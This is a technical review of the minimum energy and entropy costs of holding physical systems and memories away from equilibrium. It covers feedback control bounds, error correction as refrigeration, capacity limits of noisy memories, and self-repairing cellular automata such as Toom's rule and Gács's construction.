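In the first model, the controller adds links between existing states. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extended the argument to three other kinds of control.

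A controller can add new states, such as the intermediate steps of a catalysed reaction. It could then keep the system in those states nearly all the time, leaving few natural transitions and almost no dissipation. Horowitz and England rule this out by fixing the fraction of time that the system spends in its original states. The minimum dissipation is then the minimum without the added states, multiplied by that fraction.

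Feedback, in which a separate device responds to the system's state, can also hold a system away from equilibrium. The original bound applies unchanged. Including the device's own states in the calculation can only raise the total dissipation.

With chemical control, the controller can add or remove molecules. When two chemicals only turn into each other, the natural reaction never changes the total number of molecules. If the controller changes only the distribution of that total, it needs no continuing power, because no natural process reverses the change. The controller needs continuing power only to hold the proportions of the two chemicals away from equilibrium at a given total.

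*The Energy Cost of Controlling Mesoscopic Quantum Systems* (Horowitz and Jacobs, 2015) first proved the feedback result, for quantum devices. It showed that a controller weakly coupled to a system must supply work at least as fast as noise reduces the system's free energy. Holding a system in a single pure quantum state takes infinite power, for the same reason that cooling to absolute zero does. If the noise comes from two sources at different temperatures, the minimum power can be negative, because the system can run as a heat engine while the controller holds it steady.

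Strong coupling changes the result because it changes the system's energy levels. Suppose a qubit has an energy gap of 1 kT, and the controller must keep it in the lower level with an error probability of about 1 in 22,000. If coupling to a second qubit widens the gap to 5 kT and the damping stays the same, Horowitz and Jacobs's formula gives a minimum power about 150 times smaller. If the coupling can be chosen freely, the minimum is zero.

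### Limits on information and distance

Work published in 2026 adds two restrictions to the original bound. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) proved that a feedback controller must receive information about the system at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if control stopped. For the bit with equal wells, this rate is the minimum power divided by kT. If the bit escapes once a second, the controller needs at least 9.9 bits of information per second for 99.9 per cent reliability, and 19.9 for 99.9999 per cent.

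The controller that reaches this limit sometimes flips a correct bit. At 99.9 per cent reliability, it flips a wrong bit at a rate of 999 per second and a correct bit about once every thousand seconds. These are the rates the natural process would appear to have if viewed in reverse. If the controller acts only on its own internal record, it must release heat at a rate of at least kT times the entropy rate. When the states have equal energies, the energy bound therefore applies again, as a lower limit on the controller's own dissipation.

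Some ways of holding a system away from equilibrium dissipate free energy but require no information about the system's state. For example, a controller can keep a particle spread more widely than it would be in equilibrium by shaking it, without knowing where the particle is.

The other restriction is on how far apart interacting parts of the system can be. Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Thermodynamic cost of locally maintaining a steady state*, points out that the entropy production needed to maintain a state is not defined until we specify which controls are allowed. Reshaping the energies could in principle hold almost any state without power, but the new energies may have to link distant parts of the system, and real interactions are mostly local.

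Gopalakrishnan analysed a chain of sites in which each site has a continuously varying value and exchanges heat only with its local surroundings. In the target state, distant parts of the chain are correlated even when the values of all the sites between them are known. The entropy produced per site, in the time small disturbances take to die away, grows at least as the square of the range of these correlations. The standard formula, applied to the chain's visible motion, gives zero entropy production because that motion looks like equilibrium. The dissipation comes from heat flowing through the chain between hot and cold surroundings. A bound calculated from visible motion alone can therefore be far too low for a controller with only local parts.

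### Housekeeping heat

Physicists called the heat of maintenance "housekeeping heat" before Horowitz and colleagues calculated its minimum. The term comes from steady-state thermodynamics, which *The Physical Origins of Entropy Production, Free Energy Dissipation* (2009) traces to work by Oono and Paniconi. *Integral fluctuation theorem for the housekeeping heat* defines it as the heat "permanently dissipated while maintaining a nonequilibrium steady state" under fixed outside conditions. Changing those conditions moves the system to another steady state and produces additional heat, called excess heat. In equilibrium the housekeeping heat is zero. As *Homeostatic and Adaptive Energetics* (2022) points out in a study of ion channels, a system with nonzero housekeeping heat must be in contact with something besides a single heat bath, such as a supply of fuel.

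The bound applies to every device that could hold a given state, even though housekeeping heat varies from one device to another. The three controllers described above keep the particle in the left well equally often but have different housekeeping heats. Their total powers are 7.0, 7.6 and 11.5 kT per second, and under the bound no controller of this kind can use less than 6.9 kT per second.

Nagase, Sugimoto and Sagawa (2026), in *Geometric Decomposition of Entropy Production Based on General f-Divergences*, compare the two established ways of dividing dissipation into housekeeping and excess parts, and derive a family that includes both. In the Hatano–Sasa version, the excess part is the entropy produced as the system relaxes towards the steady state that its present driving would maintain. In the Maes–Netočný version, it is the least entropy production that could cause the change now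 taking place.

For a state that a controller is holding steady, the choice between the two versions makes no difference. The state isn't changing, so the excess is zero in both versions and all the dissipation is housekeeping. When the driving stops, the housekeeping part vanishes and all the dissipation is excess. According to the bound of Horowitz and colleagues, the least housekeeping dissipation that can hold a state equals the excess dissipation in the first instant after control stops.

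## Theory: why persistent noise forces a memory to export entropy, and at what price

A controller that holds a system away from equilibrium gives off heat, which carries entropy into the surroundings. If entropy cannot leave, a memory whose bits keep flipping soon loses everything it held, however the bits are rearranged. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues proved this in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (1996).

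The memory has n bits. In each step, a machine may apply any reversible operation, meaning one that turns different strings of bits into different strings. Noise then flips each bit with probability p. The machine cannot erase bits or bring in new ones.

### How fast the information goes

The proof measures information as the number of bits minus their entropy in bits. A string of n bits with a known value has n bits of information, and a string of n fair coin tosses has none. A reversible operation relabels the possible strings but leaves their probabilities the same, so only the noise can change the information.

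For a single bit, let the probability of a 1 be (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the bias. The noise shrinks the bias to (1 − 2p)δ. The information in the bit is

(1/ln 2) × (δ²/2 + δ⁴/12 + δ⁶/30 + …)

Every term contains at least δ², so every term shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2p)² or more. For a longer string, the proof adds up how predictable each bit is to someone who knows the bits after it. Noise in those other bits can only make them worse guides, so the same factor applies to the whole string:

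information after t steps ≤ n(1 − 2p)^(2t)

A million bits that each flip with probability 0.01 per step therefore hold less than one bit of information in total after 342 steps, and less than a thousandth of a bit after 513. Squaring the size of the memory, to a trillion bits, only doubles the time to reach the one-bit limit, to 684 steps.

Starting with more copies of a bit can achieve this logarithmic growth but not beat it. Aharonov and colleagues start with 3^t copies, and at each step they sort the copies into groups of three and keep the majority value of each group. Each step leaves a third as many copies, all still reliable. Keeping one bit for 342 steps this way takes about 10^163 copies. For qubits, if the noise replaces each qubit with a random one with probability p at each step, at most a fraction 1 − p of the information remains after each step.

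*Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) extended the result to infinite grids of cells that all update by the same reversible rule. Because noise adds disorder everywhere on the grid, disorder cannot drift from one region to another fast enough to preserve the first region's information. A block n cells across becomes indistinguishable from random noise after a number of steps proportional to log n.

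The theorem assumes that noise strikes every bit at every step, including bits the machine is not using. Aharonov and colleagues note that reversible circuits would be as powerful as ordinary ones if noise struck only the bits in use. Taati raises a similar possibility for a machine that works on a few bits at a time. In either case, the idle bits would have to sit in a good passive memory. Even where noise reaches every bit, a machine can escape the limit if it can take in fresh bits with known values during the run.

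### One cycle of a three-bit code

Error correction moves disorder into fresh bits. The three-bit repetition code, which stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, is small enough that we can follow the entropy through a whole cycle. Suppose each of the three data bits has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between corrections, and two spare bits start the cycle at 0.

The noise adds 0.056k of entropy to each data bit, or 0.168k in total. The machine then sets the first spare bit to 1 if the first and second data bits differ, and the second spare bit to 1 if the second and third differ. Both spare bits stay at 0 in 97.03 per cent of cycles. Each of the other three patterns occurs in 0.99 per cent of cycles and identifies the data bit that disagrees with the other two. The machine flips that bit.

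Both operations are reversible, so they move the entropy without destroying it. The spare bits now have 0.166k of entropy and the data 0.003k. The sum is slightly more than 0.168k because the two are weakly correlated. The data still have some entropy because two or three flips in the same cycle make the majority wrong, which happens in 0.03 per cent of cycles. The stored value therefore lasts about 3400 cycles on average, compared with 100 for a single unprotected bit.

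The spare bits must return to 0 before the next cycle. By Landauer's principle, this releases at least 0.166 kT of heat. Only a procedure that resets the two bits together and is tuned to their exact probabilities can reach that minimum. Resetting them one at a time releases at least 0.195 kT, and a procedure designed for completely random bits releases 1.39 kT, about eight times the minimum.

A machine that corrects many bits need not replace every spare bit it uses. As Boykin and Roychowdhury point out in *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* (2005), reversible operations can compress the entropy of many slightly uncertain bits into a few thoroughly random ones and leave the rest clean. A million bits, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, hold about 81,000 bits of entropy, so the machine needs only about 81,000 fresh bits.

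The gates that correct errors can also fail. Boykin and Roychowdhury's circuit for the three-bit code uses six fresh bits per cycle instead of two, arranged so that one faulty gate corrupts at most one data bit. Layering this code can make errors as rare as desired if each operation, including resets, fails less than once in 165 uses. But each layer multiplies the entropy produced per operation, so a faulty reversible computer with many layers can dissipate more than an ordinary irreversible one.

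### Error correction as refrigeration

Gottesman's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2007) compares quantum error correction to a refrigerator. Errors add entropy to the data, like heat leaking in, and correction pumps it out into cool spare qubits called ancillas. This can stop the data from continually heating up, though it can never make them colder than the ancillas.

The pump relies on parity checks, which leave the stored state undisturbed. Preskill describes a seven-qubit code in a 1997 chapter also called *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*. In this code, three ancillas record which qubit, if any, has flipped, and a second round of checks does the same for phase errors.

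Clemens and Gea-Banacloche simulated the three-bit code as a refrigerator in *A two reservoir model of quantum error correction* (2005). A hot reservoir randomly flipped both data and ancilla qubits, and a cold one cooled the ancillas at the start of each round. With strong cooling, the ancillas' entropy fell to the same low level every round, and the data decayed slowly. When the cooling was 300 times weaker, the ancillas' entropy kept rising. The checks then gave wrong results, and the data errors went uncorrected.

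Even strong cooling left some errors in the ancillas. A single wrong ancilla can make the machine "correct" a data qubit that had no error, so the damage was proportional to the error rate itself, not to its square as the code is designed to ensure. Practical schemes test the ancillas before use and repeat the checks.

*Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing* (2007), by Levitin and Toffoli, gives the minimum heat for any such scheme as the entropy of the errors multiplied by the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. For the million bits above, with a 1 per cent chance of error per step, the minimum is about 56,000 kT per step, or 2.3 × 10^-16 joules at room temperature. Surroundings at 3 kelvin would reduce this minimum a hundredfold if the error rate stayed the same.

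The free energy comes from the clean bits. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an analysis by Vlatko Vedral in which correcting one system uses up the free energy of another. A memory can therefore run on a stock of clean bits, with no other power supply, until the stock runs out.

### Noise that cleans the spare bits

A stock of spare bits usually degrades in storage because it is exposed to the same noise as the memory. Ben-Or, Gottesman and Hassidim (2013), in *Quantum Refrigerator*, asked how long a quantum computer with n qubits and no fresh ones could run, and found that whether the spares degrade depends on the kind of noise.

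Depolarising noise drives every qubit towards complete randomness, so the computer lasts only for a time that grows roughly as log n, as in the 1996 theorem. Dephasing noise disturbs a qubit's phase but does not change a qubit set to 0. Spare qubits set to 0 at the start therefore stay clean until the computer uses them, and it can run for a time that grows as a power of n. The supply of clean qubits still runs out, and Ben-Or and colleagues proved that no scheme can store even one unknown qubit under dephasing for longer than a time proportional to n³.

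Under amplitude damping, by contrast, a qubit in its higher-energy state 1 tends to drop to 0 and give its energy to cold surroundings, so a dirty spare qubit becomes clean if left alone for long enough. The machine keeps a large store of resting qubits and takes out small groups. In each group, it moves entropy from one qubit into the others, which leaves that qubit very clean, and then returns the dirty ones to the store. This lets the computer run for a time exponential in n.

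In the third case, the noise itself carries the entropy away, so the rule about exporting entropy still holds. This refrigeration takes work, because concentrating entropy in some of the qubits puts more of them into the higher-energy state. The surroundings then absorb that energy as heat. *Complexity of Local Quantum Circuits under Nonunital Noise* (2024) extends the method to circuits whose gates act only on nearby qubits, for any noise that makes a completely random qubit less random.

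### What a round of quantum error correction costs

*Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (Czartowski and Binder, 2026) lists the places where a quantum memory uses energy. The memory prepares, encodes and decodes the state once. Each round requires clean ancillas, gates and measurements for the checks, storage for the results, and a correction. Most of these energy uses depend on the hardware and have no known universal minimum, but erasing the check results takes at least kT times their entropy.

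This entropy depends on what the machine keeps. If each qubit in the seven-qubit code suffers a bit flip, a phase flip or both, each with probability 0.1 per cent per round, Czartowski and Binder's formulas give a minimum of 0.17 kT per round for erasing a single label that identifies the error. Erasing the six check results separately raises the minimum to 0.28 kT, because this ignores the correlations between them. Erasing six bits as if they were completely unknown takes 4.2 kT.

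The choice of code also matters. If two errors need the same correction, the machine does not have to distinguish them, and the label has less entropy. Each check also produces less entropy if it involves fewer qubits. Shor's code uses the least energy per qubit of the codes that Czartowski and Binder compared, but the surface code generally needs less energy in total to reach the same reliability.

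Their total excludes the classical computer that works out which error occurred, even though it may need considerable energy.

### How much a repaired memory can hold

Taati asked how much irreversibility reliable computation needs when there is noise. *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise* (Tanabe, 2026) gives the exact minimum dissipation for storing classical bits in a simple model.

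The memory has M physical bits. Noise flips each of them at an average rate λ, equally often from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, and nothing can reduce this rate. A repair mechanism also flips bits, one at a time, and can flip any given bit at a rate of at most r. It may respond to the state of the whole memory and to any additional equipment, and its rules may change over time. But the rules must be the same for every message, so the mechanism cannot use an outside copy of the message.

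Two quantities describe the result. One is the ratio of repair to noise, ρ = r/λ. The other is the density, R, which is the number of stored bits per physical bit. Tanabe proved that a large memory can reliably hold any density below

R* = 1 − h(q*), with q* = 1/(2 + ρ)

and no density above it. Here h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy, in bits, of a bit that is wrong with probability q.

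q* is the fraction of the time a single bit is wrong when repair always pushes it towards the right value at full speed. If that fraction is q, noise makes the bit wrong at a rate (1 − q)λ, while noise and repair together put it right at a rate q(λ + r). The two rates balance when q = 1/(2 + ρ). With repair ten times as fast as the noise, q* is 1/12, so one bit in twelve is wrong even under the best possible repair. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that a channel with this error rate can carry at most 0.586 bits of information per bit sent, and this is also the capacity of the memory.

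In a real memory of this kind, the repair mechanism cannot detect whether a bit is wrong from that bit alone. Tanabe showed that this does not change the capacity if a good code spreads the message over enough bits. No other arrangement can exceed this capacity, even one with correlated errors. If the memory is filled beyond its capacity, the limit on the excess shrinks by a factor of e in every interval of 1/(2λ + r). For ρ = 10, that interval is a twelfth of the average time between noise flips.

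### The price of holding it

Below capacity, the minimum entropy production per physical bit, in units of k times the flip rate λ, is

(1 − 2q) ln[ρ(1 − q)/((ρ + 2)q − 1)]

where q is now the error rate at which a channel's capacity equals the chosen density, so that h(q) = 1 − R. Multiplying by the temperature gives the power.

For a density of 0.5, q is 11 per cent. In each flip time, 1/λ, noise turns right bits wrong 0.89 times per physical bit and wrong bits right 0.11 times, a net of 0.78 errors that repair has to reverse. With ρ = 10, repair can flip wrong bits back at most 1.10 times, so it can also flip right bits the wrong way 0.32 times and still cancel the noise. These backward flips keep the dissipation finite, as they did for the controllers of the two-well system. Repair then flips a given wrong bit at 27.8 times the rate at which it flips a given right one. Each net repair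 produces k ln 27.8 = 3.32k of entropy, so the 0.78 repairs produce 2.59k per physical bit in each flip time.

Faster repair lowers the cost, down to a limit:

| Repair rate divided by noise rate | Capacity | Minimum at density 0.5, per physical bit | Minimum at density 0.5, per stored bit | Lowest possible, per stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.586 | 2.59 | 5.19 | 3.05 |
| 100 | 0.921 | 1.69 | 3.38 | 2.80 |
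| Unlimited | 1 | 1.63 | 3.26 | 2.77 |

(The last three columns are in units of k times the flip rate.)

When repair speed is unlimited, the formula becomes (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q), the same minimum that Horowitz and colleagues' bound gives for a two-well bit that is wrong a fraction q of the time. Tanabe adds a speed limit and considers every possible encoding of the message, whereas the earlier bound starts from a given set of probabilities.

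The rate at which the memory must export entropy rises without limit as the density approaches capacity, because repair then has to run at full speed with almost no backward flips. The rise is only logarithmic, so with ρ = 10, each tenfold reduction in the gap between density and capacity adds about 1.9k per physical bit per flip time.

Redundancy lowers the thermodynamic cost per stored bit, because using more physical bits for each stored bit allows each physical bit to be less reliable. With ρ = 10, increasing the number of physical bits per stored bit from two to ten reduces the cost per stored bit from 5.19 to 3.30. Further redundancy cannot reduce it below 3.05. For any ρ, the lower limit is 4 ln 2 × (1 + 1/ρ) per stored bit.

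The 1996 theorem helps explain why holding a bit requires a minimum amount of free energy. Over a short time, noise at rate λ removes at least a fraction 4λ of the memory's information per unit time, however many physical bits encode the message. Replacing each lost bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of free energy, so a stored bit needs at least 4 kT ln 2, or about 2.77 kT, per flip time 1/λ. Limited repair speed multiplies this requirement by 1 + 1/ρ.

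All these figures are for keeping a message recoverable while individual physical bits keep switching between wrong and right. Keeping every physical bit correct is much harder. Tanabe's formulas imply that keeping a million bits all correct at the same time, 99 per cent of the time, requires repair about 100 million times as fast as the noise and at least 18k of entropy export per bit per flip time. The requirement also grows with the size of the memory. An object whose exact arrangement matters therefore requires more entropy export to maintain under this noise than one that only has to preserve a message.

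### How large the codes have to be

The minimum applies to very large memories, and small ones do badly. Tanabe calculated the reliability of codes that use two physical bits for each stored bit, with ρ = 100 and an error rate of 2 per cent. With 16 physical bits, a single decoding succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time. But the decoded message has only a 5.6 per cent chance of staying the same throughout one flip time, because repair has many opportunities to settle on the wrong message. With 40 physical bits, this chance rises to 69 per cent. Tanabe also proved that some 512-bit code has less than a 10^-18 chance of failing over the same period.

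Getting close to the minimum dissipation requires larger code blocks. A memory of about a million physical bits, divided into 128 separately repaired blocks of 8192 bits, can last for a million flip times with about a one-in-ten-million chance of failure while dissipating 27 per cent more than the minimum. Dividing the same memory into eight blocks of 131,072 bits reduces the excess to 8 per cent. These results prove that suitable codes exist, but nobody has built the repair mechanisms.

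The dissipation from storing data also affects how fast a computer should run. A slow computation can dissipate less per step, but the memory has to hold the data for longer. Tanabe found the duration that minimizes a lower bound on total dissipation for one simple kind of sequential computer. If maintaining the memory dissipates 0.5k in the time one step takes at top speed, the best duration is about 2.2 times the shortest possible one. A computer can also save energy by not repairing data it no longer needs.

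### The decoder's own energy

Tanabe's minimum leaves out the energy needed to write the message and to read it at the end. Writing and reading each happen once, so they matter little over a long storage time. The minimum also leaves out the energy needed to decide which bits to repair, which is used for as long as the memory runs and could be far larger than the minimum.

In Tanabe's construction, a bit flips easily if the flip brings the memory closer to the nearest valid codeword. Finding that codeword means examining every bit in a block, perhaps thousands of them, and Tanabe assumes that this uses no energy. A chemical version would need a separate reaction for each configuration of the block, and Tanabe acknowledges that the number could be prohibitive. The parts might also have to interact over long distances.

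In a rough comparison with ρ = 10 and a density of 0.5, each net repair produces 3.32k of entropy. If the decoder erased five random bits of working memory per net repair, it would add 3.47k and more than double the total. A decoder that computed reversibly could in principle avoid much of this added entropy, but noise would also affect its working memory.

The result is therefore a firm lower limit for memories that fit the model, but a poor estimate of what a real memory would use. It also applies only to independent flips that are equally likely in both directions.

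### What separates this memory from a passive one

A magnet can hold a bit for billions of years without power, even though its spins flip constantly. This is consistent with Tanabe's result because the model assumes that every bit has a source of noise that flips it at the same rate λ in both directions, regardless of the energy of the two states or what the repair mechanism does.

Thermal noise in a magnet favours flips that lower the energy, so it removes errors as well as causing them, and the magnet needs no separate repair mechanism. The total entropy such a memory can produce is limited by how far from equilibrium it starts. For M bits that start in a lowest-energy state, the total is at most kM ln 2, however long the memory lasts.

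In Tanabe's construction, the combined rates of noise and repair have the same balance as in an equilibrium system, so dissipation can't be detected from the flips alone. But unlike in a magnet, noise produces a steady net flow of errors, which a separate fuel-driven process repairs at the same rate.

In most stored data, barriers keep heat from flipping bits, and only the flips that barriers cannot stop, such as those from radiation, require continuing repair. If each physical bit flipped this way once a year, the minimum power needed to store a gigabyte at room temperature would be about 3 × 10^-18 watts, not counting the decoder's energy use.

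## Theory and simulation: memories that repair themselves by fixed local rules

Tanabe's ideal memory relies on a decoder that examines whole blocks of bits, but active repair can be much simpler. A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its value based only on that value and those of its neighbours. Some cellular automata keep a stored bit for a very long time despite noise.

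Such a memory stores one bit by starting with every cell at 0 or every cell at 1. Noise then flips scattered cells, which a vote among neighbours easily corrects. In a large grid, however, chance faults eventually produce a solid island of wrong cells of any given size. An island is harder to correct because a cell in the middle of it has only wrong neighbours. Repair has to work inwards from the edge, but a cell there has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and nothing nearby shows which side is the island.

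### Toom's rule

In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Toom proved that a simple rule overcomes this. At each step, every cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours.

A square island of 1s, three cells wide and surrounded by 0s, shrinks from its north-east corner. The corner cell has a 0 to the north and a 0 to the east, so it becomes 0. Every other cell in the island has a 1 to its north or its east and keeps its value. No cell outside changes, because none has 1s on both of those sides. At the second step, the two cells next to the missing corner have 0s to the north and east, so they become 0. Three more cells become 0 at the third step, two at the fourth and the last one at the fifth. A square island n cells wide disappears in 2n − 1 steps, so one 100 cells wide takes 199.

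Islands of other shapes disappear for the same reason. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) explains this by enclosing the island in a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the south-west. A cell just west of the triangle stays correct because it and its northern neighbour are both correct, and a cell just south stays correct because it and its eastern neighbour are. Cells along the sloping side have correct neighbours to the north and east, so they become correct. The sloping side moves inwards by one row of cells per step, whatever the size of the triangle.

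This constant speed protects the memory from biased noise, which favours one value over the other. In an Ising magnet, even a weak field makes a large enough droplet grow. The same happens if each cell votes with all four of its nearest neighbours. Without noise, that rule leaves a square island unchanged. Unbiased noise helps to wear the island away, but this takes about n² steps, so the edge of a larger island retreats more slowly. Biased noise pushes the edge outwards at a speed that does not depend on size, so large enough islands grow. Under Toom's rule, neither the speed of erosion nor the speed of this outward push depends on size, and if faults are rare enough, erosion is faster for every island. Gács shows a simulated island shrinking even though each cell has a 4 per cent chance of a fault at each step and every fault favours the island. By contrast, *Peierls bounds from Toom contours*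 (2022) reports that nearest-neighbour voting loses one of the two stored values at any rate of one-sided noise.

A finite grid still loses its bit eventually, but the expected time grows exponentially with the grid's width. How much noise the rule can tolerate is less certain. *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (2025) proves that it withstands a fault rate of at least 1 in 12,000 updates, while the simulations that Gács cites suggest about 6 in 100, roughly 700 times as high.

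Ray, Laflamme and Kubica (2023), in *Protecting information via probabilistic cellular automata*, tested the effect of biased noise by simulating a generalisation of Toom's rule on a triangular lattice. When noise flipped cells equally often in both directions, the bit's lifetime grew exponentially with the lattice's width as long as the two flip probabilities totalled less than 0.197. When flips in one direction were seven times as likely as in the other, the limit fell to 0.067. Above that limit, the lifetime increased with lattice size up to a certain size and then decreased.

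### Gács's automaton in one dimension

An island on a line of cells has two ends and no corners to erode, and under a majority vote noise moves each end back and forth at random. Drechsler and colleagues note that the one-dimensional Ising chain cannot keep information at any positive noise rate, and neither can any other one-dimensional system with local interactions that obeys detailed balance. Many specialists believed that all other noisy one-dimensional automata would also lose information, a claim known as the positive rates conjecture.

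Peter Gács refuted the conjecture in 1986 for cells that update together, and later for cells that update at independent random times. The later construction appears in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács 2018), a revision of a 2001 paper. He divides the line into blocks of cells called colonies. Each colony runs a program that makes it behave like one cell of a second automaton, with its state stored in an error-correcting code. These simulated cells form colonies of their own, which simulate the cells of a third automaton, and so on.

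The program corrects a single fault within a colony, so damaging a simulated cell takes at least two faults close together in space and time. If the probability of damage at one level is ε, it is therefore roughly ε² at the next. A probability of one in a thousand falls to about one in a million at the next level and one in a trillion at the level after that. An island too large for the lowest level to correct amounts to a small fault at some higher level.

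The colonies exist only as patterns in the cells' states, so noise can destroy them too. Part of each cell's rule therefore erases the remains of broken colonies, and neighbouring colonies rebuild what is missing. In one version, the hierarchy forms by itself from a line of identical cells.

This construction proves that repair without an overseer is possible in one dimension, but it is very far from a practical design. Gács remarks that keeping a single bit this way seems to require all the organisation needed for reliable computing in general. Lake and Ro (2025), in *Squeezing codes*, write that the automaton's complexity has made even simulating it too daunting.

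### New rules in two dimensions

For decades, nearly all the simple memories of this kind that physicists studied were versions of Toom's rule. Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, showed that there are many others. They proved a theorem about rules in which a cell takes the majority value of some chosen cells in the three-by-three block around it. With all cells updating together, such a rule withstands weak noise of any bias unless the chosen cells form a pattern that looks the same after a half turn. Toom's rule therefore withstands this noise, but a majority vote among a cell and its four nearest neighbours does not, because those five cells form a symmetrical cross. Another five-cell rule tolerated random values in about 26 per cent of updates, compared with about 14 per cent for Toom's rule,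 but its limit was only 4 per cent when every fault favoured the same value.

They then searched for rules other than majority votes. A three-by-three block has 2^512 possible rules, about 10^154, which is too many to test one by one. So they trained small neural networks to erase large islands in the presence of noise, then converted each trained network into an ordinary rule for two-valued cells. Of 1000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories, none of them a majority vote. One of these rules works only with noise. Without it, small islands of one value survive indefinitely, but a moderate amount of noise biased towards the other value removes them.

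Lake and Ro designed rules that remove islands by squeezing them. In their rule R, the cells hold +1 or −1. In one step, every −1 spreads to the cells north and south of it, and in the next, every +1 spreads to the cells east and west. A square island of −1s becomes two cells taller and two cells narrower in each pair of steps, so an island ten cells wide vanishes after five pairs. An island of +1s becomes shorter and wider until it vanishes. Lake and Ro proved that the rule keeps its bit under weak noise of any bias if the cells update simultaneously.

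### Where the free energy enters

All these rules are irreversible. Once Toom's rule has removed an island, the grid is identical to one that never had an island, so the rule has erased the information about where the errors were. By Landauer's principle, erasing that information must add entropy to the surroundings.

The way cells interact under Toom's rule also shows that the rule needs a supply of energy. A cell responds to its northern neighbour, but that neighbour does not respond to it. Stahl, Lake and Khemani (2026) point out in *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* that this one-way influence is impossible in equilibrium, where any two interacting parts must influence each other in the same way.

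Their paper describes a physical system that produces the one-way influence from ordinary two-way forces and a flow of heat. It is a version of the Brownian ratchet, in which hot surroundings jiggle a gear and a cold pawl lets the gear advance but not slip back. Two stacked grids of magnetic spins, hot "leaders" and cold "followers", replace the gear and pawl. Each leader interacts with the follower at its own site with strength J, and more weakly with the followers to the north and east. With the values used in the simulations, flipping a leader takes only 0.4J of energy if both of those neighbours differ from the follower at its own site, and at least 2J otherwise. The hot surroundings readily supply 0.4J, so leaders flip mainly when Toom's rule requires it. The cold follower then copies its leader and rarely flips back.

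Nothing in this system measures a cell or calculates a correction. When Stahl and colleagues simulated it with both layers at the same temperature, it was an ordinary Ising magnet, which cannot keep its bit indefinitely in a field. With the layers at different temperatures, it withstood a field up to a limit that, for small temperature differences, grew in proportion to the difference. They also proved that a suitable two-temperature system can imitate, as accurately as desired, any local rule whose cells update at independent random times. Rules whose cells update together can be imitated using a single cold bath and energies that vary periodically.

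They identify the cost as the entropy produced by heat flowing from the hot layer to the cold one, but give no figure, and leave open how much entropy production it takes to protect a given number of bits for a given time. There appears to be no published dissipation rate for Toom's rule, Gács's automaton or the newer rules. *Entropy production in the majority-vote model* has the closest calculation, for a different local voting rule, and found that the rate of entropy production has a singularity at the noise level where the majority disappears.

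The energies in the two-layer design give an estimate of the entropy produced by a single correction. Removing the corner cell of an island moves 0.4J from the hot layer to the cold one. If kT is 0.1J in the hot layer and 0.04J in the cold one, this produces 6k of entropy. Heat that flows between the layers without correcting anything produces additional entropy.

The two-well formula of Horowitz and colleagues gives a minimum for the whole grid. If noise flips every cell at the same rate in both directions and repair keeps 99 per cent of cells correct, each cell needs at least 4.5 kT in the average time between noise flips. A grid of 100 by 100 cells therefore needs at least 45,000 kT in that time to hold its one bit. Tanabe's ideal memories need only about 3 kT per stored bit in the same time, because their individual bits can be wrong almost half the time, whereas a local vote works well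 only if most neighbours are right. However, Tanabe's figure excludes the energy used by the decoder, whereas in the two-layer magnet the heat flow drives both the choice of which spins to flip and the flips themselves. Doubling the width of the grid quadruples the minimum power but roughly squares the lifetime.

Heat also limits the size of such memories. Gács and John Reif designed a three-dimensional automaton that computes reliably by copying each symbol across a whole plane and applying Toom's rule within the plane. Gács later pointed out that nobody could build it to arbitrary size, because each cell steadily produces heat that must be removed separately. The total heat grows with the device's volume, which increases faster than the surface through which the heat escapes. A flat grid avoids the problem because every cell can release heat from its face.

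### Quantum memories

The four-dimensional toric code holds a quantum state without power if the only noise is thermal. In October 2026 Drechsler and colleagues gave the first proof that, with a four-dimensional version of Toom's rule, it also withstands noise that ignores energy, provided that the noise is weak enough. If the code is L sites wide, the error in the stored state after m rounds of repair is at most

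2Cm exp(−cL)

where C and c are positive constants. Adding a fixed number of sites to the width therefore multiplies the number of safe rounds by a fixed factor.

The proof reduces the quantum problem to two classical ones. Each correction depends only on the results of parity checks, and the checks that reveal bit flips are separate from those that reveal phase flips. The two kinds of error therefore evolve as two classical random processes. Drechsler and colleagues proved that the quantum memory's error is at most the sum of the probabilities that these processes lose their stored bits. They bounded each probability using an earlier theorem by Charlene Ahn on the four-dimensional Toom rule.

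Self-repair can also work in two dimensions, where stabilizer codes have no energy barrier that grows with their size. Drechsler and colleagues report that Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi have constructed a self-repairing two-dimensional quantum memory using Gács's method, in which automata simulate more reliable automata.

### The shared clock

Most of these proofs assume that all cells update at the same instant. Lake and Ro object that this requires a clock that never fails and that reaches every cell at once, however far apart the cells are. A memory with such a clock still depends on something that coordinates the whole system, even though no central controller checks it for errors.

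The clock matters more for some rules than for others. In Lake and Ro's simulations, rule R tolerated noise in about 15 per cent of updates with a clock and about 3 per cent without one. Their rule T keeps its bit when the cells update together but quickly becomes disordered when they update independently, even without noise. All 37 memories that Pajouheshgar and colleagues found by training still worked in simulation without a clock. By altering some of these, they produced rules that keep their bit only if the cells do not update together.

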